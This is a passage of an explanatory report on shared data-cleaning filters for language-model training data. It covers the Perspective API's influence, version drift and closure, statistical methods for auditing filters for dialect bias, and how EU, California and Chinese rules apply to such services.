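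*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even stronger correlation, averaging 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives 0.1–0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, and the questions may not have been comparable. A set of questions with more surprising outcomes tends to produce a higher correlation, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasts wrong in the same direction.

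Similarity is harder to measure when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar their answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

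In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this scale. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20–32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so the objection does not account for all of their similarity. Neither team compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same requests, which would show how much of the similarity is unusual.

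*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared values more directly. It gave ten leading models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and found correlations of 0.99–1.00 between the values that any two models favoured. The comparison uses overall results for ten broad values, so two models could disagree about many individual dilemmas and still score close to 1. The ranking of values was also similar among the 47 people in the study, so much of the models' agreement may reflect values that people commonly share.

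Models' political views differ more. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites research that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quarter of a popular political test. It also cites research in which Chinese models favoured centralised government and Western models favoured liberal democracy. If the second finding is right, developers can give their models different politics despite whatever the models have in common.

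### What could cause the similarity

None of these studies compared developers who share a cleaner with developers who don't, so none shows that shared cleaning makes models alike. The similarities could instead arise because developers start with much the same web pages, train on text written by each other's models and use similar post-training methods. Accurate models may also make similar mistakes because they get only the hard questions wrong.

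Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines as one possible explanation for similarities between models, along with training on text written by other models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models' preferences became more alike as the models got larger, and it proposes overlapping pretraining data as a driving factor. Neither study tested its explanation, and the overlap could come from Common Crawl itself, without any shared filter.

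We have better evidence about when in training similarity arises. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) finetuned a Llama base model on a small set of examples that showed it how to format a metaphor. None of the examples were about time, but the model still had a favourite comparison for it, a river. After the team added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still called time a river in 48% of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change this. The preference therefore seems to come from pretraining.

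That makes filtering a possible cause but doesn't establish it. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often a comparison appeared in the pretraining text could not by itself predict which option the model would favour. They suspect that the way language models learn may naturally lead to convergence. In that case, models would become more alike even if every developer cleaned its data differently.

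A direct test would start with the same raw web pages and train two groups of models from scratch. One group would share a filter, and each model in the other would have its own, with every filter removing the same amount of text. If the first group had more failures in common, the shared filter would be the likely cause.

### How Perspective spread

The Perspective API is the best-documented case of many researchers and developers relying on one provider's judgments about text. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It was free, covered 18 languages and returned a score in about a tenth of a second. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day.

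Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. Eighteen were critiques, and the researchers sorted the rest by how they used the tool:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with other toxicity detectors | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Studies of online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering of training data | 29 |

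Researchers can test a filter on a model that nobody outside the laboratory ever uses, so the 29 papers aren't a count of finished products.

Perspective's popularity also made it harder to avoid. Two widely used tests of language models, RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, relied on its scores, so developers who wanted to compare a new model with older ones needed the same tool. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers adopted it largely because it had become the standard, not necessarily because it was the most valid measure.

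It's less clear which major laboratories filtered their data with Perspective. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, a 2023 interview with Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman, names Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the quoted answers, Vasserman says these companies used Perspective to test their models, but she describes filtering only as something a developer "might" do. The claim that they also used it to reduce harmful training data is in the reporter's introduction, which attributes it to Vasserman. The evidence that all four shared a test is therefore stronger than the evidence that they shared a filter. The evidence of filtering is stronger for Google, whose researchers have reported using Perspective to filter data.

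### A score that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users couldn't choose to stay on an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that Perspective had first scored by September 2020. When they scored the openings again in February 2023, around 10,000 that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 others now did. The paper reports a net 49% fall in toxic openings, a figure Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but its own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

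The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM had ranked 37 models by how often they produced toxic text. Rescoring the same text changed 13 models' results and caused 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although the benchmark was only about six months old.

The new scores may well have been better, because slang changes and the old model had known faults. But a developer who removed everything scored above 0.5 in 2020 would have removed different text from one who did the same in 2023, and neither could have reproduced the result later. Jigsaw said it couldn't tell users about every update.

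Hartmann and colleagues cite research which found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, another limit missing from the published documentation. A developer who submitted whole pages would have received scores for only their opening lines. The football post could have passed if both swear words came after that point.

### One tool for filtering and grading

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so a model could seem less toxic merely because it had stopped writing in AAL. A developer who relied on such a test would see the filter's mistake as an improvement.

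Hartmann and colleagues argue that this happened across the whole field. Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels for training new toxicity detectors, then judged the detectors by how well they matched Perspective. A detector that copied Perspective's mistakes would score higher than one that avoided them.

The argument is convincing, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. The survey gives each paper a single label, so it can't show how many developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to test that model. The team acknowledges that its account of this loop rests on qualitative evidence and the survey. A developer can break the loop by having AAL speakers rate the model's answers.

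### The closure of Perspective

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites "now less demand for a standalone tool" as one reason, and says the company will not directly help users move to another tool. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check old scores or produce new ones for comparison. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve part of the record.

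Everyone who still uses Perspective has to replace it at the same time, which is a risk with any online service. The FineWeb-Edu classifier is safer in this respect because developers can keep their own copies. Someone who tampered with a shared provider could also affect all of its customers at once.

Closing Perspective won't undo its influence, because models trained on text it filtered will still lack whatever it removed. Some replacements also share its origins. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw had released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

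### What developers gain by sharing

Perspective's history also shows why a shared service can be good. In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels before users found this problem. A second audit traced it to the training data, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Jigsaw added harmless comments containing such words and now tests for this bias.

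Every later user benefited from that repair without having to find the fault. If five developers had built private filters with the same fault, each would have had to find it separately, and some might never have. Jigsaw also published the problem and ran a competition to reduce it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. They warn that Perspective attracted so much criticism partly because it was unusually open, and that tools nobody can inspect may be no better.

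Later studies found that Perspective still flagged posts by LGBT people and AAL speakers too often after the repair, and no update could give models that had already finished training the text the filter had removed. Repairs also change scores, which made older results impossible to compare with newer ones. Numbered versions would largely solve the comparison problem, because developers could move to the repaired filter while researchers kept access to the old one.

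Small developers have the most to gain from a shared cleaner. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* credits filters such as FineWeb-Edu's with cutting the text needed to reach a given level of performance by up to a factor of ten. A small company would probably struggle to build an equally good filter on its own.

A better shared filter can reduce the average harm while increasing the risk that every model has the same gap. In the example of the five developers, suppose the shared filter drops the pages with probability 0.1, half the probability for each private filter. The expected number of models lacking the pages falls from 1 to 0.5, but the chance that all five lack them is 10%, compared with 0.03% for independent private filters. Most users would be better off with the shared filter, except those who depend on the pages it drops, because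 they would have no other model to turn to.

Customers can reduce this risk by changing the settings. VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* notes that Perspective's users could choose the confidence threshold for treating a comment as toxic. If five developers choose thresholds ranging from 0.5 to 0.9, a page that scores 0.7 will stay in some datasets and be removed from others.

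All five developers remove a page that scores 0.95, even though their thresholds differ. Perspective gave that score in 2018 to "I saw his ass yesterday", the harmless AAL sentence that Sap and colleagues tested. At least one developer would have needed a different classifier or an unusually high threshold to keep sentences like that one.

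## How to test a data-cleaning service for bias

Suppose an auditor takes 2,000 web pages that a detector has tagged as a minority dialect and 2,000 comparison pages in standard English, and runs them all through a service's filter. The filter keeps 600 of the tagged pages and 900 of the others. The retention rates are 30% and 45%, which gives a retention ratio of 0.67. (All the page counts in this example are invented.)

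Bias could produce these numbers, but so could a faulty dialect detector or a difference in page length. How many of these explanations an auditor can rule out depends mostly on access. The tests range from one that needs only the filter's scores to one that needs enough data and computing power to train models.

### Sending prepared texts to the filter

An auditor who can submit text and read the score can test for bias by comparing the scores of two sentences that differ in one respect. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Lost in Moderation* to test five commercial moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. They replaced the name of a dominant group with that of a marginalised one and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, so any change in score had to come from the name. The method assumes that the two versions are otherwise equivalent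 and that neither carries a hidden insult.

A pair of texts testing for dialect bias would say the same thing in two varieties of English, like the two sentences about seeing someone yesterday that Sap and colleagues gave to Perspective. A native speaker of the dialect should write that version, because otherwise the test may measure how the filter reacts to a bad imitation.

Unlike the counts of 600 and 900, pairs can show that a filter reacts to dialect itself, but they don't show how many real pages it removes as a result. If a service removes everything scoring above 0.5, a change from 0.2 to 0.4 removes nothing, while a change from 0.45 to 0.55 removes the page. Scores also don't show what causes the bias. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their study of Perspective's closure that outsiders could measure the tool's bias against African American Language (AAL) but couldn't tell whether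 it came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of training text.

An auditor can also submit real text that people have already labelled. In *Lost in Moderation*, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. The study took five million queries, and one part needed two weeks of continuous requests because some services limited how fast it could send them. The 4,000 pages in the example would take just over an hour at one page per second. At the prices the study lists, and with 3,000 characters per page, checking them would cost about $12 at Amazon and $60 at Google. Cost is a small obstacle to one audit, but a larger one to testing dozens of groups after every update.

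Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, propose a way to use fewer queries. Their program trains two small models to reproduce the scores it has seen so far. It makes one show the largest gap between groups that still fits those scores, and the other the smallest. It then submits the texts on which the two models disagree most, and repeats until the range is narrow enough. The gap is a difference in ranking accuracy:

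gap = AUC for group A − AUC for group B

AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. On a deliberately biased classifier, the program needed an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while ordinary stratified sampling needed 5,956. The reduction was smaller with GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from biographies. There the program needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748, or 148 and 212 when an error of 0.05 was acceptable. The method reduces queries but not labelling, because the auditor still needs the correct answer and group for every text in the pool.

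### Comparing what went in with what came out

Scores cover only one filter, so to follow pages through a whole pipeline, an auditor needs the raw pages, the cleaned pages and an identifier that links them.

The cleaned pages alone are not enough. Suppose the auditor finds 600 dialect pages and 900 comparison pages in a finished dataset. Very different filters could have left them there:

| Dialect pages before cleaning | Comparison pages before cleaning | Retention rates | Retention ratio |
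|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 30% and 45% | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 60% and 60% | 1.00 |
| 700 | 3,000 | 86% and 30% | 2.86 |

Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of the C4 blocklist only because they had a version of the dataset made without it. If the raw text came from Common Crawl, an outsider can compare the cleaned data with the archive to see what is missing, but not which step removed it. If the raw text is private, only the customer can make the comparison.

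A customer could also plant the 4,000 test pages in an ordinary batch and look for them in the output. The batch needs to be ordinary because a service that keeps the top 10% of pages judges each page against the rest. The count of lost pages should exclude those removed because the dataset has another copy, but the customer should record a loss of dialect when the service rewrites a dialect page as a tutorial in standard English.

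The number of test pages matters too. The usual 95% interval for a retention ratio is:

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/600 − 1/2,000 + 1/900 − 1/2,000)

Converting back from logarithms gives an interval of about 0.61 to 0.72, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. With 200 pages in each group and the same rates, the interval would be 0.51 to 0.87. With 20 in each, it would be 0.29 to 1.52, which is too wide to be useful.

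Later steps in a cleaning pipeline have fewer pages left to test, so bias there is harder to detect. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) found this problem in a classifier that screens TikTok videos. The classifier reads only the first 64 word pieces of text from each clip, which kept a median of 57% of the text from Vietnamese clips and 76% from English ones, a statistically significant difference. At the final decision, harmless clips with no detected language had a false-alarm rate eight points higher than English clips, but the comparison used only 12 and 46 clips. The gap was not statistically significant, but a simulation gave the test only an 11% chance of detecting a gap that size, so the result is very little evidence that the decisions were fair. An auditor of a cleaning pipeline should likewise test each step separately and send extra pages to the late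 ones.

### Checking the labels before blaming the filter

The interval of 0.61 to 0.72 takes the dialect tags as correct. Suppose that only 40% of the tagged pages are really in the dialect, which is 800 pages. The other 1,200 are mistakes. The retention rate for true dialect is then:

true rate = (0.30 − 0.60 × rate for mistagged pages) ÷ 0.40

The answer depends almost entirely on what the mistagged pages are. If they are ordinary pages, the filter probably keeps 45% of them, the same share as for the comparison pages. If they are lists of search keywords, it might keep 20%.

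| | Mistagged pages are ordinary | Mistagged pages are keyword lists |
|---|---|---|
| Mistagged pages kept, out of 1,200 | 540 | 240 |
| True dialect pages kept, out of 800 | 60 | 360 |
| Retention rate for true dialect | 7.5% | 45% |
| Retention ratio | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The filter could be removing nearly all the dialect, or there could be no gap. A bigger test set wouldn't show which is true, because tagging 20,000 pages with the same detector would only narrow the confidence interval.

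Native speakers could easily tell whether the mistagged pages are ordinary pages or keyword lists by reading 100 tagged pages that the filter kept and 100 that it removed, without knowing which were which. If the mistagged pages are ordinary, true dialect makes up 10% of the tagged pages that the filter kept and 53% of those it removed. If they are keyword lists, the figures are 60% and 31%.

An assumption of 40% is not pessimistic, since native speakers confirmed fewer than half of the tagged C4 pages they read for Deas and colleagues. That team used a second program that looks for 17 grammatical features, such as the "be" in "He be driving". It is reliable enough to describe trends in a large collection but not to label single pages.

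Some groups are easier than others to label from what people write about themselves. Lucy and colleagues labelled websites by country using locations given on their "about" pages, and estimate that 91% of these labels are correct. They left out race and gender, which people state less often on such pages.

### Matching on topic and length

Even with perfect labels, the two sets of pages may differ in other ways. Suppose the filter ignores dialect completely but dislikes short pages, keeping 10% of them and 50% of long ones. If half of the dialect pages are short and only an eighth of the comparison pages are, the totals come out the same as before:

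| | Dialect pages | Kept | Comparison pages | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,000 | 100 | 250 | 25 |
| Long | 1,000 | 500 | 1,750 | 875 |
| All | 2,000 | 600 | 2,000 | 900 |

The simplest remedy is to pair each dialect page with a comparison page of similar length on the same topic, though this can be hard. Deas and colleagues tried to sample texts of similar length, but their AAL documents still averaged 510 words or word pieces, while the others averaged 785. Lucy and colleagues instead used regression to estimate the effect of region on a score while holding topic, length and type of author constant.

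An auditor should report both the matched and unmatched ratios. The matched ratio shows whether the filter responds to the dialect itself, while the unmatched ratio shows how much dialect text the developer loses. For example, if speakers of a dialect mostly write short posts, a rule against short pages removes much of their writing even if the rule doesn't depend on dialect.

### Having people re-judge the removed text

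The filter in the example removed 1,400 tagged pages and 1,100 comparison pages. Retention counts can't show whether those removals were correct, so someone has to read the removed pages. *mOSCAR* (2024), which presents a multilingual dataset of web documents, reports a small manual check of its toxicity filter. The check covered 1,000 removed documents each in English and French, and found 568 with toxic content. The filter was right 28% of the time if 568 is the total for both languages, or 57% if it is the count for each.

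Reviewers should see kept and removed pages mixed together, without the filter's verdict. They should also consider the harm of keeping each page as well as the harm of removing it, as the raters did for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Those raters' 85% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, as the formula for kappa shows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

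Their kappa of 0.46 implies a chance agreement of about 72%, because both raters wanted to keep most of the sentences.

Agreement also depends on the question. The three AAL speakers who read pages for Deas and colleagues had a kappa of 0.75 on whether a text had features of AAL, and 0.62 on whether a native speaker had probably written it. Their kappa was 0.19 on whether a language model should produce such text, and −0.02, no better than chance, on whether the text was a harmful stereotype. People can therefore check dialect labels fairly reliably, but their judgments of harm vary a lot from person to person.

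A majority vote hides disagreement among raters, so it is better to keep every rating and report a range. If all three raters would restore 200 of the 1,400 removed pages, and at least one would restore 700, then between 14% and 50% of the removals were wrong.

### When equal retention is the wrong target

Suppose now that the labels are right, the lengths match, and reviewers have read all 4,000 pages. They consider 800 of the dialect pages worth keeping, and 1,400 of the comparison pages. The filter kept 60% of the good pages and 10% of the bad ones in both groups:

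- dialect: 480 good pages + 120 bad ones = 600
- comparison: 840 good pages + 60 bad ones = 900

The retention ratio is still 0.67, but a good page has the same chance of being kept in either group. *Lost in Moderation* compares groups by this standard, equal error rates.

For toxicity filters, equal error rates are usually a better standard than equal retention, because abusive and pornographic pages mention some groups more often than others. Dodge and colleagues sampled pages removed from C4 that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that most were offensive or sexual. To equalize retention, a developer would have to restore some of those pages or discard good pages about other groups, and neither would help gay users much.

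Equal error rates are evidence of fairness only if the reviewers' judgments are fair. If reviewers rate dialect pages as worse because they are in dialect, a filter with the same prejudice can pass the test. This is a good reason to have speakers of the dialect review the pages.

The right target also depends on the filter's job. An English detector is supposed to keep all English, so it should retain genuine English pages at equal rates. A developer who wants a model to understand a rare dialect may need more dialect pages than either standard would keep, because so few exist to begin with. They could keep those pages at a higher rate.

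### Training two models that differ only in the filter

None of these tests shows how the filter affects a model. To find out, an auditor has to train two otherwise identical models, one on the filtered data and one on the same raw data with an equal amount of text removed at random. Training a third model on the filtered data with the wrongly removed dialect pages put back would show whether losing those pages caused any difference between the first two. The auditor could then test how well each model predicts new writing by dialect speakers, and whether it rates their job applications lower.

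A set of 2,000 pages is far too small for this because it would be a tiny fraction of the billions of tokens used in training, so the service has to clean a whole training set. At the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues reported, training two versions three times each would cost $210,000. Smaller models cost less, but their results may not hold for large ones. Stranisci and Hardmeier plan to study how filters relate to the language of the resulting models, which their benchmark did not cover.

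### Choosing what to test, and testing again

Testing every group for which a word list exists makes false alarms more likely. If a filter treats 20 groups fairly and an auditor tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Subasi and Chudziak used the Holm correction, which limits this risk by comparing the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

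A shorter list also helps. It should include groups that the customer's users belong to, groups that similar filters have treated badly, and topics that no benchmark covers. Stranisci and Hardmeier propose involving associations that work against discrimination, which may know of problems that researchers wouldn't think of. An auditor can also sort a sample of removed pages by topic to look for unexpected patterns, then test those topics on fresh pages, since reusing the same sample would make chance patterns look like findings.

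A test result applies only to the version of the filter and the thresholds that were tested. *Lost in Moderation* repeated two of its experiments about three months later and got consistent results, but Perspective's scores changed a great deal between 2020 and 2023, with no version number to mark the change. An auditor should therefore save the test pages, scores, date and settings, and run the same pages again after each update. The auditor should also keep some of the pages secret, because the provider could otherwise tune the filter to pass the test.

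### Tools for open datasets and closed services

Open datasets are much easier to inspect. An auditor can use RedPajama-v2's published scores to try different thresholds without running the filters. Lucy and colleagues released their 10.3 million labelled websites along with working copies of the ten filters. Search tools such as the ones behind *What's In My Big Data?* and *Infini-gram mini* can find or count phrases in a dataset, but not in the pages its makers removed. Someone also has to maintain these tools, and Dodge and colleagues planned to host their searchable index of C4 only until the end of 2021.

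None of these can open a commercial service, but the pages they provide make good test material for one.

| Test | Open filter or dataset | Commercial scoring service | Commercial curator, such as DatologyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared texts | Anyone can run it | Anyone with access to the service | Customers, if the software shows scores |
| Few-query auditing | Rarely needed | Useful, if the service returns scores | Little use |
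| Input against output | Needs the unfiltered version | Works for pages the auditor submits | Customers |
| Re-judging removed text | Needs the unfiltered version | Works for pages the auditor submits | Customers who keep the removed pages |
| Two models | Anyone who can pay | Possible, but needs a very large number of queries | Customers who can pay |

Methods that need few queries suit a service like Perspective, which charges outsiders per request or limits how many requests they can make. They don't solve the problem of testing DatologyAI, because its software runs in the customer's own cloud. A customer can process as many test pages as its computing budget allows, but an outsider can't submit any.

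## Who should audit a data-cleaning service

Running 4,000 test pages through a filter costs very little. It's harder to find an auditor who can get pages into the filter, judge the results well and publish them freely. Each likely candidate lacks at least one of these abilities.

| Candidate | Access | Competence | Independence | Reason to look for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service | Filters and presets, but often not customers' pages | Knows the software best | None | Weak unless customers ask |
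| The developer who buys from it | Its own raw pages, cleaned pages and settings | High at a large laboratory, low at a ten-person company | Partial, since it sells the resulting model | Strong only for faults that lower benchmark scores |
| An independent auditor | Whatever a contract allows | Can be high | Depends on who hires and pays | Reputation, though repeat business can work against it |
| A regulator | Can compel the companies that the law covers | Often limited | Independent of the company, but not of politics | Legal duties and public complaints |
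| The people whose text the filter removes | Usually none | Best judges of their own dialect | High | Strongest |

### The service and its customers

Finding and fixing a fault takes the least work at the service itself, because one test of a new version covers a default that every customer uses, and one repair reaches all of them. Jigsaw made such a repair when it reduced Perspective's bias against sentences that named an identity.

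But a service that tests itself chooses the tests, and it can lose sales by reporting the results honestly. Jigsaw's openness about Perspective helped attract criticism that closed tools escaped. Similarly, a service that publishes poor results on text in dialect may lose a customer to a rival that has never tested its own performance on dialect.

The customer can test the service on its own pages, with the settings it uses. It can also write audit rights into the contract, such as numbered versions, advance notice of changes and a copy of every removed page. A large laboratory could easily use these rights, but a small one like Arcee may find it harder, because it hired a supplier so that it could concentrate on other work.

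Customers miss some of the same problems as the supplier, because both tend to judge a filter by benchmark scores. A single customer also can't see whether its model has the same gaps as other customers' models.

### Independent auditors

An outside auditor with access to several customers could make that comparison, which no customer could make alone. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor could learn that two companies run the same classifier at similar thresholds, then publish the overlap without naming them.

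A data-cleaning service has good reason to keep its classifier private, along with the thresholds, reference text and rewriting instructions that are much of what it sells. But trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the share of pages a filter keeps. An auditor can report that the filter kept 30% of dialect pages and 45% of comparable pages without revealing how it scored them.

Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor that the service hires and can replace next year has a reason to choose easy tests. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July, offers a partial remedy. Under it, the European Commission is responsible for the outside checks that certain high-risk systems need before sale, and it delegates them to approved testing organisations. The company selling the system pays the testers directly, but they act for the Commission, which can withdraw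 the work if they do it badly.

That arrangement doesn't cover data cleaning as such. The closest support for a private audit of training data is *Recital 67* of the AI Act, an explanatory passage before the binding articles. It lets companies use certified third-party services, including verification of data governance, to meet the Act's data rules for high-risk systems. A developer could hire such a firm to check its data-cleaning service, but the recital doesn't require this.

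Academic researchers usually aren't funded by the company they audit, so they avoid that conflict of interest. They produced most of the evidence on open filters, but they can't submit pages to software that runs in a customer's cloud.

### The people whose text disappears

The supporter who wrote the football post doesn't know that a filter scored it. As Ziems and colleagues note, many people whose writing goes into training data never agreed to its use and don't know about it. They can't complain about a removal they never hear of, so someone has to approach them.

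Speakers of a dialect can tell whether a page is genuine, and they may recognise harmless uses of a word that other raters would call abusive. Some would rather keep their community's writing out of commercial models, so an auditor who asks only how to retain more of it is assuming that the community wants it used.

It's difficult to decide who speaks for a group. Ziems and colleagues say there is no formula for choosing which affected people to involve, but suggest looking for those with little say in the design and those most likely to be harmed. Even well-chosen reviewers will disagree. The three speakers of African American Language who read C4 pages disagreed about harmful stereotypes.

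Reviewers also need pay and some protection, since the work can involve reading a lot of abuse and pornography. If we assume, for illustration, a speed of two minutes a page and pay of $30 an hour, three people reading 4,000 pages each would need 400 hours in total and cost $12,000. That is a small cost for a company with DatologyAI's revenue, but a volunteer group would struggle to supply 400 hours after every update.

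### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act places the documentation duty on the company that provides a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. *Annex XI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that company to record its "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", how it obtained and selected the data, and any methods it used to detect identifiable biases. The company must show these records to regulators on request but doesn't have to publish them.

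If Arcee sold a model in Europe, Arcee would have the duty, although DatologyAI would know most of the answers. The annex also adjusts the detail required to the model's "size and risk profile". It sets no format for reporting a filter, so it's unclear whether a regulator would accept a sentence about removing low-quality text or expect thresholds and retention rates. Annex XII requires the developer to give some information about curation to companies that build products on the model, which could help downstream customers ask better questions.

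The public gets less information. The Act also requires a summary of the training content, and WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes the required template as covering "high-level information". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers must list the websites that supplied the most data. This list could show that a model relied heavily on newspapers, but not which pages a filter removed from a site or which small sites it removed altogether. The template also covers how developers remove illegal content, but that wouldn't include the removal of legal text such as a match report in dialect.

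Article 25 comes closest to putting a duty on the data-cleaning service. It covers suppliers of tools, services or processes used in a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants. The supplier and the company responsible for the system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The July amendments made breaches of this article punishable by fines.

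There are several gaps in this duty:

- **Distance.** A company that builds a hiring tool on Arcee's model would need an agreement with Arcee. Article 25 doesn't clearly require another between Arcee and DatologyAI, whose filters affected the tool only through the model.
- **Free tools.** Suppliers who release tools to the public under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is itself a general-purpose model. The exemption would cover a classifier that thousands of developers download, provided its licence qualifies.
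- **Fines.** The new penalty covers the duties of "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention suppliers of tools or services, so it's uncertain whether a cleaner that sells no AI system of its own could be fined.
- **Timing.** The European Union postponed the duty to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, a delay of 16 months. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it now starts on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

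The same amendments make one kind of audit easier. Testing whether a filter removes text by gay people or a religious minority can require processing data about sexuality or religion, which European privacy law restricts. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendments extend this permission to companies that provide or use other AI systems and models. They don't mention separate cleaning services, which would presumably have to do such work on a developer's behalf.

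### California's law and the lawsuit against it

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available in the state to publicly post a summary of their training data, including for systems released as far back as 2022. FindLaw's copy of the statute lists twelve items for the summary, including whether the developer did "any cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the datasets, and for what purpose.

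An earlier draft of the bill required "a description of any cleaning", according to analyses by the California Senate Judiciary Committee and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final wording is weaker, since a developer could arguably comply by writing that it cleaned its data to improve quality.

That item counts only changes made "by the developer", and the statute puts duties only on the developer of the AI system. On a literal reading, a company that bought finished data could answer "no" even if a supplier had thrown away 93% of the original text. Mondaq's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* advises developers to review datasets from third parties, but a review doesn't settle what they must disclose about a supplier's cleaning.

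Other items could reveal the supplier indirectly. Developers must state the sources or owners of their datasets and whether they bought or licensed any. They must also state whether they used synthetic data generation, with no exception for work by a supplier. The definition in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* covers artificial data that is made from "seed data" and shares some of its statistical characteristics. Rewritten web pages probably fit that definition, so a reader might learn that a supplier had rewritten pages but not that it had filtered them.

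*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply. The resulting summaries have limited uses. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), an illustrator may learn from one where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Someone looking for a blog post that a filter removed would learn even less, because none of the required items covers retention rates or discarded text.

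Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", and that forcing companies to disclose their contents is unconstitutional. On March 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

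xAI appealed. California's attorney general told the appeals court that the law requires factual information to help consumers choose between models, which makes it a regulation of commercial speech only, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief in support of the law, argues that large AI companies control too much of the information about how their systems work. The court had not published a decision as of November 28.

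Lawfare explains that US transparency laws trigger scrutiny under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and that the result of a case can depend on how strictly the court applies it. This will affect any American plan to make data-cleaning services publish audit results. A law requiring a company to publish the share of data it keeps would probably be easier to defend than one requiring it to describe its own filter as biased.

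### When a government decides what counts as clean

A regulator can demand access even if a company refuses. The EU's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to give it access to their systems and keep relevant data, and it can appoint independent auditors. Keeping data matters because an audit of filtering may fail if the developer has deleted the pages it filtered out. But this authority mainly covers AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model and those on very large online platforms, and it doesn't clearly extend to a separate cleaning company.

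National equality bodies may also obtain documents that companies produced under the Act if they need them to protect people from discrimination. People whose text the filter removed could therefore benefit from the evidence indirectly, through these bodies, but someone would first have to suspect that the filter had caused the discrimination.

The danger is that a government that can inspect a filter may also want to choose what the filter removes. The Chinese state already makes that choice. In a 2024 document, TC260-003, the national cybersecurity standards committee told companies that offer generative AI to reject any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content, and to filter the rest with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The harmful categories include discrimination and violence, but also incitement to subvert state power and damage to the country's image. A national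 standard on the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect in November 2025.

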